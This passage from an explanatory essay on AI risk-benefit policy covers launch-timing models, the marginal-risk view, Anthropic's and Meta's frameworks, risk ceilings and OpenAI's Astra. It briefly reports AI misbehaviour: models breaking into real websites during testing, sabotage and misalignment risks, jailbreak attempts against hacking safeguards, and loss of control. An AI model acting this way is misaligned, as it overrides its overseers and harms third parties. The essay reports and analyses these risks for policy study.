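t = (1/s) · ln[p(m₀ + d + s) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by 10% a year, which makes s about 0.105. Without discounting, the term in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 1.07, and the best delay is eight months. With 3% discounting it is 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the two delays are 9.4 and 11.3 years, and if it starts at 5%, society should launch immediately in both cases.

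When safety research is slow, the best policy depends much more on discounting. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best policy is to launch at once without discounting, but to wait 29 years with 3% discounting. With no progress, discounting changes the best policy from launching at once to never launching.

Bostrom also considers a case in which life after a successful launch is twice as good, and people are averse to risk and discount the future at 3%. In that case, a society that starts at 50% risk and cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year should wait 8.4 years before launching. The launch would still have about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

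Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of the full transition, since they can then study that system and use it to help with the work. The best policy in many of these scenarios is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If developers can test for danger during the pause, they should launch early when the tests go well and hold back when they don't. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

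Bostrom doesn't claim the calculations settle policy. A badly designed pause might move the work to less careful countries or turn into a permanent ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out everyone not yet born, and Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays can be best if the aim is to protect humanity's whole future. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic objects that living people also care about their children and about the world not ending. The reply is that the interests of existing people may be one component of a more complicated moral view, and that it helps to study each component separately.

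By Bostrom's figures, the old and the ill have the most reason to want AI developed quickly. But in *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and worries about dying in an AI apocalypse before 65.

### What slowing down would cost

Bostrom has to assume how quickly safety research reduces risk, because nobody has measured it. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studied what a regulator could promise without knowing that rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The model covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts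 18 months, with half the computing power going to capability research and 5% to safety. Gan assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI during that time, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The regulator promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1% a month, and to delay each stage of development by no more than a year so that a rival cannot take the lead. Without further safety knowledge, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. On Gan's central assumption, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. It has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted 12-month delay. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than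 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

One policy that can keep both promises is to do only safety research at first and then follow the normal course of development. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that starts a year late can match the original pace of capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest can go to safety or customers. If safety research is only just productive enough for a version of this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

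Gan reports services and risk separately, without converting one into the other. Dividing the loss of services by the fall in risk gives a loss of about 0.2% of five years' services for each percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Almost anyone would accept that loss to keep control of AI, but it is low partly because the starting risk is so high. A regulator who believed the starting risk was 1% would expect to remove at most one percentage point, however much service customers gave up.

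A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), compares two ways to find computing power for safety research. Taking it from customers reduces their service but leaves the development schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays better models. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, with more of the safety effort coming early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

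The better source of extra computing power depends on the share customers would get once development is finished. If that share would be above 63.5%, they would lose a lot from delay, so it is better to take the extra computing power from their current service. If it would be below 63.5%, it is better to slow capability research. The threshold is the same whether the starting risk is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on where the computing power should come from.

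Companies may not slow down even when the expected harms of AI exceed its expected benefits. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, firms race above a certain market size even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The money companies invest in AI is therefore weak evidence that its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

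### The inputs that change the verdict

These economic models cover advanced AI as a whole, but a regulator usually has to decide about one release, for which the acceptable risk could be hundreds of times smaller. If an AI model permanently raised everyone's consumption by 0.1% (an invented figure), the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's second model, with γ at 2, would be at most about 1 in 13,000, compared with about 1 in 20 (4.9%) for advanced AI as a whole. A developer therefore could not use the 4.9% figure to defend a 1% risk from its latest AI model.

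Even for AI as a whole, the result depends on a few inputs. Jones quotes two median estimates of extinction risk from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the lower of which is 5%. At that risk, with γ at 2 and growth of 10%, advanced AI narrowly fails the test. It passes easily if γ is close to 1 or if AI halves the death rate.

The assumed growth rate is also very optimistic. If AI raised growth from 2% to only 3%, the cut-off would be 1.5%. In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that "weak links", the tasks that computers cannot yet do, are likely to delay the large gains. They may also bring the dangers forward, so that society faces much of the risk before it sees much of the growth. This is because damage to one link can do great harm, for example if somebody uses AI to hack the financial system.

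The acceptable risk also depends on whose income goes into the formula. With γ at 2, a society that consumed half as much per person as the United States should accept a risk of up to 10%, while one that consumed twice as much should accept only 2.4%. Jones makes the same general point about individuals, noting that poorer people have more to gain from growth. Adding everyone's welfare together gives one answer for the whole population, even though its members would choose different levels of risk.

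Other models are just as sensitive. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, used game theory to study whether two rival powers would do better to race towards superintelligence or to stop. Racing is in each country's interest if it regards the harm from losing control as modest, but a moratorium becomes the better choice once that harm is great enough. An extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024), was corrected in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden cases in which a pause was the best policy.

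Jones replies to this kind of criticism that the papers were never meant to settle the question. *The A.I. Dilemma* is meant to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, and some of its results are useful to a regulator even if nobody knows the true risk. If γ is 2 or more, a developer cannot justify an extinction risk of more than a few per cent by promising wealth, however much it promises. Good evidence that AI will lengthen lives would be a much stronger justification.

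Gan's work suggests that if a regulator knew safety research was as productive as the central assumption states, the company could spend seven and a half months on safety before resuming development. Customers would then lose 4.1% of five years' services instead of 13%. Measuring the productivity of safety research could therefore be worth many times the money spent on it.

Research alone cannot settle every input. Economists can estimate γ from how people behave, but how much weight to give the future and whether to count people who don't yet exist are partly moral decisions. Two regulators with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite verdicts. If they published their calculations, though, the public could see which assumption they disagreed about and debate it.

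## The view that a model should be judged by what it adds

Jones and Bostrom compared a world that has advanced AI with a world that doesn't. A developer deciding whether to release one more model is rarely choosing between those two worlds, because people can already use similar models from other companies. Some people therefore think a model should be judged by its marginal benefit and marginal risk, meaning what it adds to the models and tools people already have.

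### How the comparison works

Let B be the yearly benefits of all the models that people can use, and H the yearly expected harm from them.

Marginal benefit: B with the new model − B without it

Marginal risk: H with the new model − H without it

The model passes if its marginal benefit is greater than its marginal risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion a year in benefits and $5 billion in expected harm if nobody else had anything like it. If a rival's model would bring 95% of both anyway, the new one would add only $1 billion of benefits and $0.25 billion of harm. It passes either way, but its net benefit falls from $15 billion a year to $0.75 billion.

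Counting only what a model adds changes the verdict only when it shrinks the benefits and risks by different amounts. A model released after equally good ones adds little benefit, but if its safeguards are poor, it may give criminals their first easy access to a dangerous skill. A model with unusually strong safeguards can even reduce overall risk if hospitals and power companies adopt it in place of a less reliable one.

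The difference a release makes also lasts only until rivals catch up. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If a rival is going to publish an equivalent in six months, a developer that withholds its model gives up six months of benefits and avoids six months of risk. That delay can still matter a lot, because a catastrophe during those months would be permanent, and software companies could use the time to fix security flaws before criminals had the means to find them.

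Researchers worked out much of this view in a debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics must show how much an open model adds to what people can already do with a search engine or a closed model, after allowing for existing defences, and not just that it can help with something dangerous. They concluded that research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, was too limited to determine the marginal risk. This weakened the case against open release but did not show that open release was safe.

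The debate also exposed a weakness in any company's decision to hold back a model it considers too dangerous to release. Özcan and colleagues point out that another company can freely publish the weights of such a model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A single careless publication therefore permanently lowers the marginal misuse risk of every comparable model released later.

### Choosing the baseline

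The natural baseline for a new model is the set of models already available, which changes with every release. Suppose each of ten successive models raises the yearly risk of catastrophe by a quarter. Each developer could describe its own addition as modest, but after the tenth release the risk would be more than nine times what it was at the start.

A fixed baseline prevents that drift. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, uses one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The policy's example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Newer models from rivals therefore don't affect whether an Anthropic model crosses the threshold, although they can affect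 whether Anthropic goes ahead.

The same baseline has to apply to both benefits and risks. If a developer argues that its model adds no danger because criminals have equivalent tools, it can't also take credit for everything its users achieve, since most of them could use an equivalent tool too.

### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic has published the fullest attempt by a developer to make this comparison. It started in 2023 with a stricter approach, under which it would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Even then, it allowed itself an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces the exception's history.

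Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from strong safeguards for future models and could weaken them if others lagged behind. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

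Anthropic says the current policy is meant to make sure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", which is similar to how ICRP describes justification. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than the models already covered. The report must set out the threats, the test results and the safeguards, and then assess the remaining risk. It must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy has no formula for this, no list of benefits to count and no standard of proof.

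Anthropic has to do more if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is lower. In that case it must also:

- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- describe any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more advanced ones
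- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees who appoint some of the directors. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must publish the extra analysis if it relies even partly on marginal risk, so it might have to do so in some cases where the two executives can still approve the report alone.

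Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but its policy doesn't require it to reassess the benefits. A model could therefore be on sale for months before the company explains why its benefits justify its risks.

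### What Anthropic counted in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first report under the new policy and covers four threats. Anthropic rated the risk of an AI model sabotaging an organization's work as very low but not negligible, and gave the same rating to the risk of people using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty."

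For each threat, the company considered both the risk its systems add beyond that from other developers' systems and the "absolute" risk, meaning the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. It judged both to be low, so it did not have to rely on the argument that its systems add little to the existing risk.

Anthropic counted three kinds of benefit, and only where it believed it was doing something beyond what the rest of the industry does:

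- **Beneficial uses.** Anthropic puts extra effort into fields such as medicine and education. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.
- **Safety practices that others can copy.** The company develops safeguards and training methods, makes them cheaper to use, and hopes that competitors and lawmakers will adopt them.
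- **Information about AI.** It publishes test results and research on its models' failings, and it advises governments.

The main omission is the value that ordinary customers get from Claude, which economists have tried to estimate in dollars for AI systems generally. Leaving it out makes some sense in a marginal comparison, since most customers could switch to another model. But some presumably chose Claude because it does something better, and Anthropic didn't estimate that difference or put a value on the other benefits. It also counted only catastrophic risks, which leaves out lost jobs and everyday misuse.

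Anthropic was franker in acknowledging that building powerful models may help other developers build theirs sooner. They can train on Claude's outputs (distillation) or learn from leaked ideas, and Anthropic's commercial success attracts investment to the whole industry. Companies with weaker safeguards could then build dangerous models. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but Anthropic suggests that it could reduce risk too, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. The company doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

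Suppose a rival's poorly protected model would cause $10 billion of expected harm a year. If Anthropic leads the rival to release it two months earlier, that adds about $1.7 billion of expected harm, which counts toward Anthropic's marginal risk even though it comes from the rival's model.

The determination is two sentences long. Anthropic concludes that the risks are low, apart from the "difficult-to-analyze caveat" about acceleration. It then says it believes its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because that work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

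Anthropic describes the February report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, not of any single model. The current policy applies the assessments to each model the report covers, although Anthropic can group similar models together. But if a model's main benefit is that it keeps Anthropic at the frontier, almost any commercially successful model would pass the assessment. To judge one release, the company would have to show what it would lose by withholding that model. Delaying a release by a few months might reduce its influence very little.

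The February report does make a more specific comparison about a single safeguard. Anthropic considered extending its filters to cover more of the work that could lead to new biological weapons. It worried that this would delay useful research in the life sciences, and it wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm. The company therefore looked more closely at how a filter would hinder science than at how its models contribute to it.

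### The August report and Model 2

In April, between the two main reports, Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and warned that it would have to improve its safeguards faster to keep risks low.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that its models act against people's intentions where the damage could be severe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the 186-page document in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), explains that Anthropic's argument supported a rating of very low, but the company chose the higher one because it had become less certain.

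The August report also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest released model. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Mowshowitz estimated that the gap on a broader index of abilities equaled only about a month of progress. Staff already used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it doesn't intend to release.

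Model 2 is hard to judge by a marginal comparison. Customers don't use it directly, so its benefits have to come through Anthropic's own research and products. Its risks include sabotage inside the company and theft of the weights. If it was the best model in the world, as Mowshowitz suspects, no competitor's model could serve as a baseline for its extra abilities, and all of the added risk came from Anthropic. Model 2 also shows that a company can stay at the frontier while keeping a strong model off the market, which makes it harder to argue that every release is necessary to stay there.

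According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic again concluded that its continued development passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits it listed this time included the delayed release of Mythos Preview, its refusal to allow certain uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, and its alignment research. Most of these are ways Anthropic behaves responsibly while building frontier models. They are benefits only compared with a world where a less responsible company has Anthropic's place.

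Some of the August figures can be used to estimate how much benefit might be needed to outweigh a "low" risk. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, as a high estimate of the chance of an attack with a new biological weapon. It also calculated that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If a model raised the 0.2% by a tenth (an invented figure), it would add 0.02 percentage points, a fiftieth of that 1% chance. For an event as damaging as Covid-19, the added expected damage would be at least $2 billion a year. Anthropic expects a new weapon to be at least ten times as damaging, which would raise the figure to $20 billion or more. A company needs at least a rough value for the model's benefits to tell whether they exceed that amount.

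### Meta's broader account of benefits

When Meta announced its risk framework in February 2025, in *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, it promised to consider the benefits of its technology as well as the catastrophic risks. It sets its risk thresholds by how much its own models would help somebody carry out a cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack. But the benefits it describes, such as free access to powerful tools, more competition and American economic leadership, come from open-source AI in general. Many of those would exist without Meta's next model, so a fair comparison would count only the part of the benefits that depends on that model.

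The announcement does not specify how much benefit would justify how much risk. Meta also lists as a benefit that outside researchers can test an open model and report its faults. This is closer to a marginal benefit, because they could not do this nearly as well with a closed model.

The benefits Anthropic considers are narrower and fit a marginal comparison better. It has also published its reasoning twice. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its framework, which does not commit Meta to publishing such an assessment.

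### Who checks the answer

In both frameworks, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether its benefits justify its risks, whereas under the radiation rules a regulator decides. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument, but "they decide what is a good argument." A developer that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that the benefits justify the risks.

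Judging a model by what it adds leaves more room for wishful thinking, because the developer has to estimate its competitors' abilities and safeguards as well as its own. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information about its competitors.

Even Anthropic's estimates of its own models can rest on thin evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined part of the February report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's tests of their ability to work independently, so Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that the risk from automated research was very low.

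Anthropic can also be wrong about its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in August that the lapse lasted eleven months. It was therefore probably under way when Anthropic wrote its February report. Mowshowitz describes another case, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during testing and broke into real websites three times. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

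Both failures are public because Anthropic disclosed them, which is the best reply to the complaint that it assesses itself. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind after seeing how much embarrassing information they contained. Williams and Freund point out that no other frontier company explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way, although they also describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework." They would like Anthropic to help build up independent reviewers and to require board approval for every model above a certain capability level.

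Anthropic has since moved some way in that direction. It is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its notice about independent evaluators. It also proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that every frontier developer have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of its risk reports. Anthropic's own policy still usually makes such a review optional, and Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request one in August. A reviewer could check the evidence on risk fairly well, but would have little to check on benefits until Anthropic tries to measure them.

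### Counting safety work as a benefit

Two of the three kinds of benefit in the February report consist largely of AI safety work. Critics can reasonably object that much of this work is needed only because companies like Anthropic build frontier models. ICRP's 1983 formula subtracts the cost of protection from the benefits of a practice, so a nuclear power station's shielding doesn't count as a benefit of nuclear power.

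There is also a danger of counting the same work twice. Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) already lower the model's risk, so they shouldn't be counted again as a benefit. They add a benefit only where they make other companies' models safer or help governments and researchers.

That part could be substantial if other companies will build frontier models whatever Anthropic does. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on those frameworks when writing laws. This is a real benefit compared with a world where the other companies carry on without Anthropic, but compared with a world without frontier models, it is closer to reducing risks that those models created.

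Anthropic's influence on other developers can also make them less careful. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like its Risk Reports in return. Anthropic can't measure how much its safety work helps other developers to be careful or how much its models help them to go faster, yet it counts the first effect as a reason to continue and treats the second as a caveat. A more cautious assessment would leave both out or include a range for each.

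### When every developer points to the others

The most serious problem with the marginal view is that every developer can pass the test while the industry fails it. Imagine five companies with interchangeable models that together bring users $60 billion a year. If one company withdraws, its users switch and lose only $1 billion. As before, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

In the first row of the table, the danger is misuse. A criminal needs only one of the five models, so the chance of catastrophe stays at 1 in 100 per year as long as any of them is available. In the second row, the danger is that a model causes a catastrophe by itself, and each of the five has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so each year.

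| Source of the risk | Withdrawing one model | Withdrawing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of any available model | Loses $1bn of benefits and averts nothing: $1bn worse off | Loses $60bn and averts $100bn: $40bn better off |
| A separate accident risk in each model | Loses $1bn and averts $10bn: $9bn better off | Loses $60bn and averts $50bn: $10bn worse off |

When the risk is misuse, each company can truthfully report that its own model makes no difference to the risk, so all five models stay on the market at a net cost of $40 billion a year. The marginal comparison works well when the risk is separate accidents. It shows that there are too many models, which a test of the whole industry would not reveal because the five together still do more good than harm. Pointing to competitors is therefore a much weaker excuse when the danger is that a developer's own model gets out of control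 than when the danger is misuse.

Anthropic describes the situation as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for. The game-theory model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues supports part of the argument, because its firms race even when success has negative expected value.

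It is hard to say how far a pause would set a company back. OpenAI paused its training runs for two weeks after its security failures in 2026, and Mowshowitz remarks drily that "we did not lose to China", but two weeks is too short to prove much. When OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model over possible cyber risks, an analyst quoted by Axios thought Anthropic might pull ahead.

The collective-action argument is weakest for whichever company is in front, because nobody else yet offers what its best model can do. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. The company promises to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Rivals catch up within months, so it will rarely have evidence that clear. It also promises to match its competitors'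 safeguards if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Without that evidence, it will make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard that a rival has adopted at a reasonable cost.

The argument also treats other companies' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of those risks depend on what Anthropic does. The company acknowledges that a release can speed up competitors. Williams and Freund argue that a pause could slow them down, by showing that a leading developer takes the danger seriously and prompting governments to act. They doubt that a report would have the same effect if the developer admitted in it that the risk was unacceptable but still defended a release.

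Despite this, Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and they came to view the rewrite more favourably than at first. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the old commitment and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that the company openly admit it may go ahead even if risk across the industry is high.

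Other critics are less forgiving. Mowshowitz thought the rewrite left Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about when to release a model. Some people had believed the commitment to pause was binding. Williams and Freund report that these people lost trust in the company, which had never corrected that impression.

If the problem is collective, the solution must be partly collective too. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic should, by its own logic, press harder for regulation. The company recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. In policy proposals published in June 2026, Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passes a rigorous federal law.

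A regulator with authority over all five companies in the example could weigh their models together and withdraw them all if the danger was misuse. A national regulator might not have that authority. If two of the five companies were abroad, withdrawing the other three would cost users $3 billion a year without reducing the misuse risk. The regulator could achieve the $40 billion gain only if the other countries agreed to act too.

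## The view that benefits cannot buy catastrophic risk above a limit

Some people would set a risk ceiling, a level of catastrophic risk that a developer may not exceed whatever the benefits, much as dose limits protect people from radiation however useful the source is. If the ceiling is a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance fails, whether it is worth $20 billion a year or $20 trillion. Without a ceiling, a large enough benefit can outweigh a chance of catastrophe, whether a regulator counts all of a model's benefits or only the ones it adds.

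### Why some people want a ceiling

Weighing costs against benefits works best when society can survive its mistakes. If a factory explodes, its owner can compensate the victims' families and regulators can write better rules for the next factory, but nobody could do either after human extinction.

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside made a similar argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They accepted that AI's benefits could justify negligible risks, but thought the risk of extinction was far too high for rapid development to be prudent. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, whereas a new drug endangers only the patients who take it. They recommended developing AI slowly and carefully until the risk was negligible, and gave as an example less than 0.001% per century, which is less than 1 in 10 million a year if spread evenly.

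Supporters of a ceiling also worry that developers can inflate vague benefits until they outweigh any risk. Suppose that each year a model brings $20 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, or $100 billion in expected harm. It fails a net-benefit test by $80 billion. If the developer then claims that the model also has a 1% chance each year of making a medical discovery worth $10 trillion, expected benefits rise by $100 billion and the model passes. Nobody could disprove the claim before release, but under a ceiling the developer would gain nothing by making it.

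A ceiling should also be easier to enforce, because the regulator has to examine only the risk, not the benefits, which safety regulators are poorly placed to judge. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, describe limits on intolerable risk as one of the few mechanisms that might lead companies to refuse a release. They want the limits to include a margin of safety. They also want governments, academics and civil society to help set them, since food and drug manufacturers don't decide alone whether their products are safe.

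### Häggström's taxi

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The family declines. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. Many millions of customers would get a very useful product, but there was some risk that the model would try to take control of the world and perhaps kill everyone.

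Häggström acknowledges three differences between the driver's case and Altman's. The family knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The possible benefits and harm are vastly greater with AI. The driver also asks the passengers for permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people at risk. Häggström thinks all three give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has.

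The size of the stakes is the least convincing reason for a ceiling. In the taxi example, a passenger with 40 years left to live takes a 1% risk of death to save five minutes, and so loses nearly five months of life on average. The trade is absurd because the benefit is so small. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack, the family might well tell the driver to take the risk. The example shows that a trivial benefit cannot justify a 1% risk of death, but a supporter of a ceiling has to show that a huge benefit can't justify it either.

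Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilization would be nothing to worry about, but a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is harder to dismiss because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that number very seriously but wouldn't base a ban on it alone, since philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. If future generations are counted, even the 10⁻³⁰ risk amounts to trillions of expected deaths on some estimates of how many people could ever live, and by the same reasoning nobody could justify crossing a street.

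The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson's own is 2%. Häggström states no limit but puts the current risk well into double-digit percentages, far more than Häggström would accept. Others may dispute that estimate, but Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before release.

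### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, studied how other industries set limits on risk and how AI developers could use them. They distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. A capability threshold doesn't specify how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want such a weapon and how well society has prepared.

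AI companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate its risk. Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to deaths and work out how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit. That level would become the capability threshold, which the company would use for most of its decisions. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, so their proposal is looser than a strict limit on risk.

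Koessler and colleagues argue that whoever sets a risk threshold should always consider benefits, and that greater benefits can justify a higher threshold. They note that under some guidance, including HSE's, officials should disregard benefits once a risk is above the unacceptable level, but they take this to refer to applying an existing threshold. So a regulator could consider AI's potential medical benefits when choosing the threshold, but a developer whose model exceeded it could not use those benefits to justify an exception.

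A company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. Setting a limit in advance makes that harder, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. One remedy is to ask different experts about separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent and releasing it, so that no single assessor determines the result.

Koessler and colleagues allow that a company might find that a capability threshold permits too much risk and still keep it because the capability is so useful. A strict supporter of risk ceilings would not allow this.

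### What companies have changed

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. That year, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, though they could define these by capability rather than by likelihood and severity of harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks, and Meta announced its own in February 2025.

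OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian law, is a partial step towards a risk threshold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework treats a risk as systemic if one incident involving a model could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. This definition specifies how severe the harm must be, but not how probable, beyond requiring that it be foreseeable.

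Reaching a capability threshold doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release, added safeguards, and concluded that these "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not quantify the remaining risk or say how much would have been too much.

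OpenAI now also requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, before staff can use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

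### The model OpenAI held back

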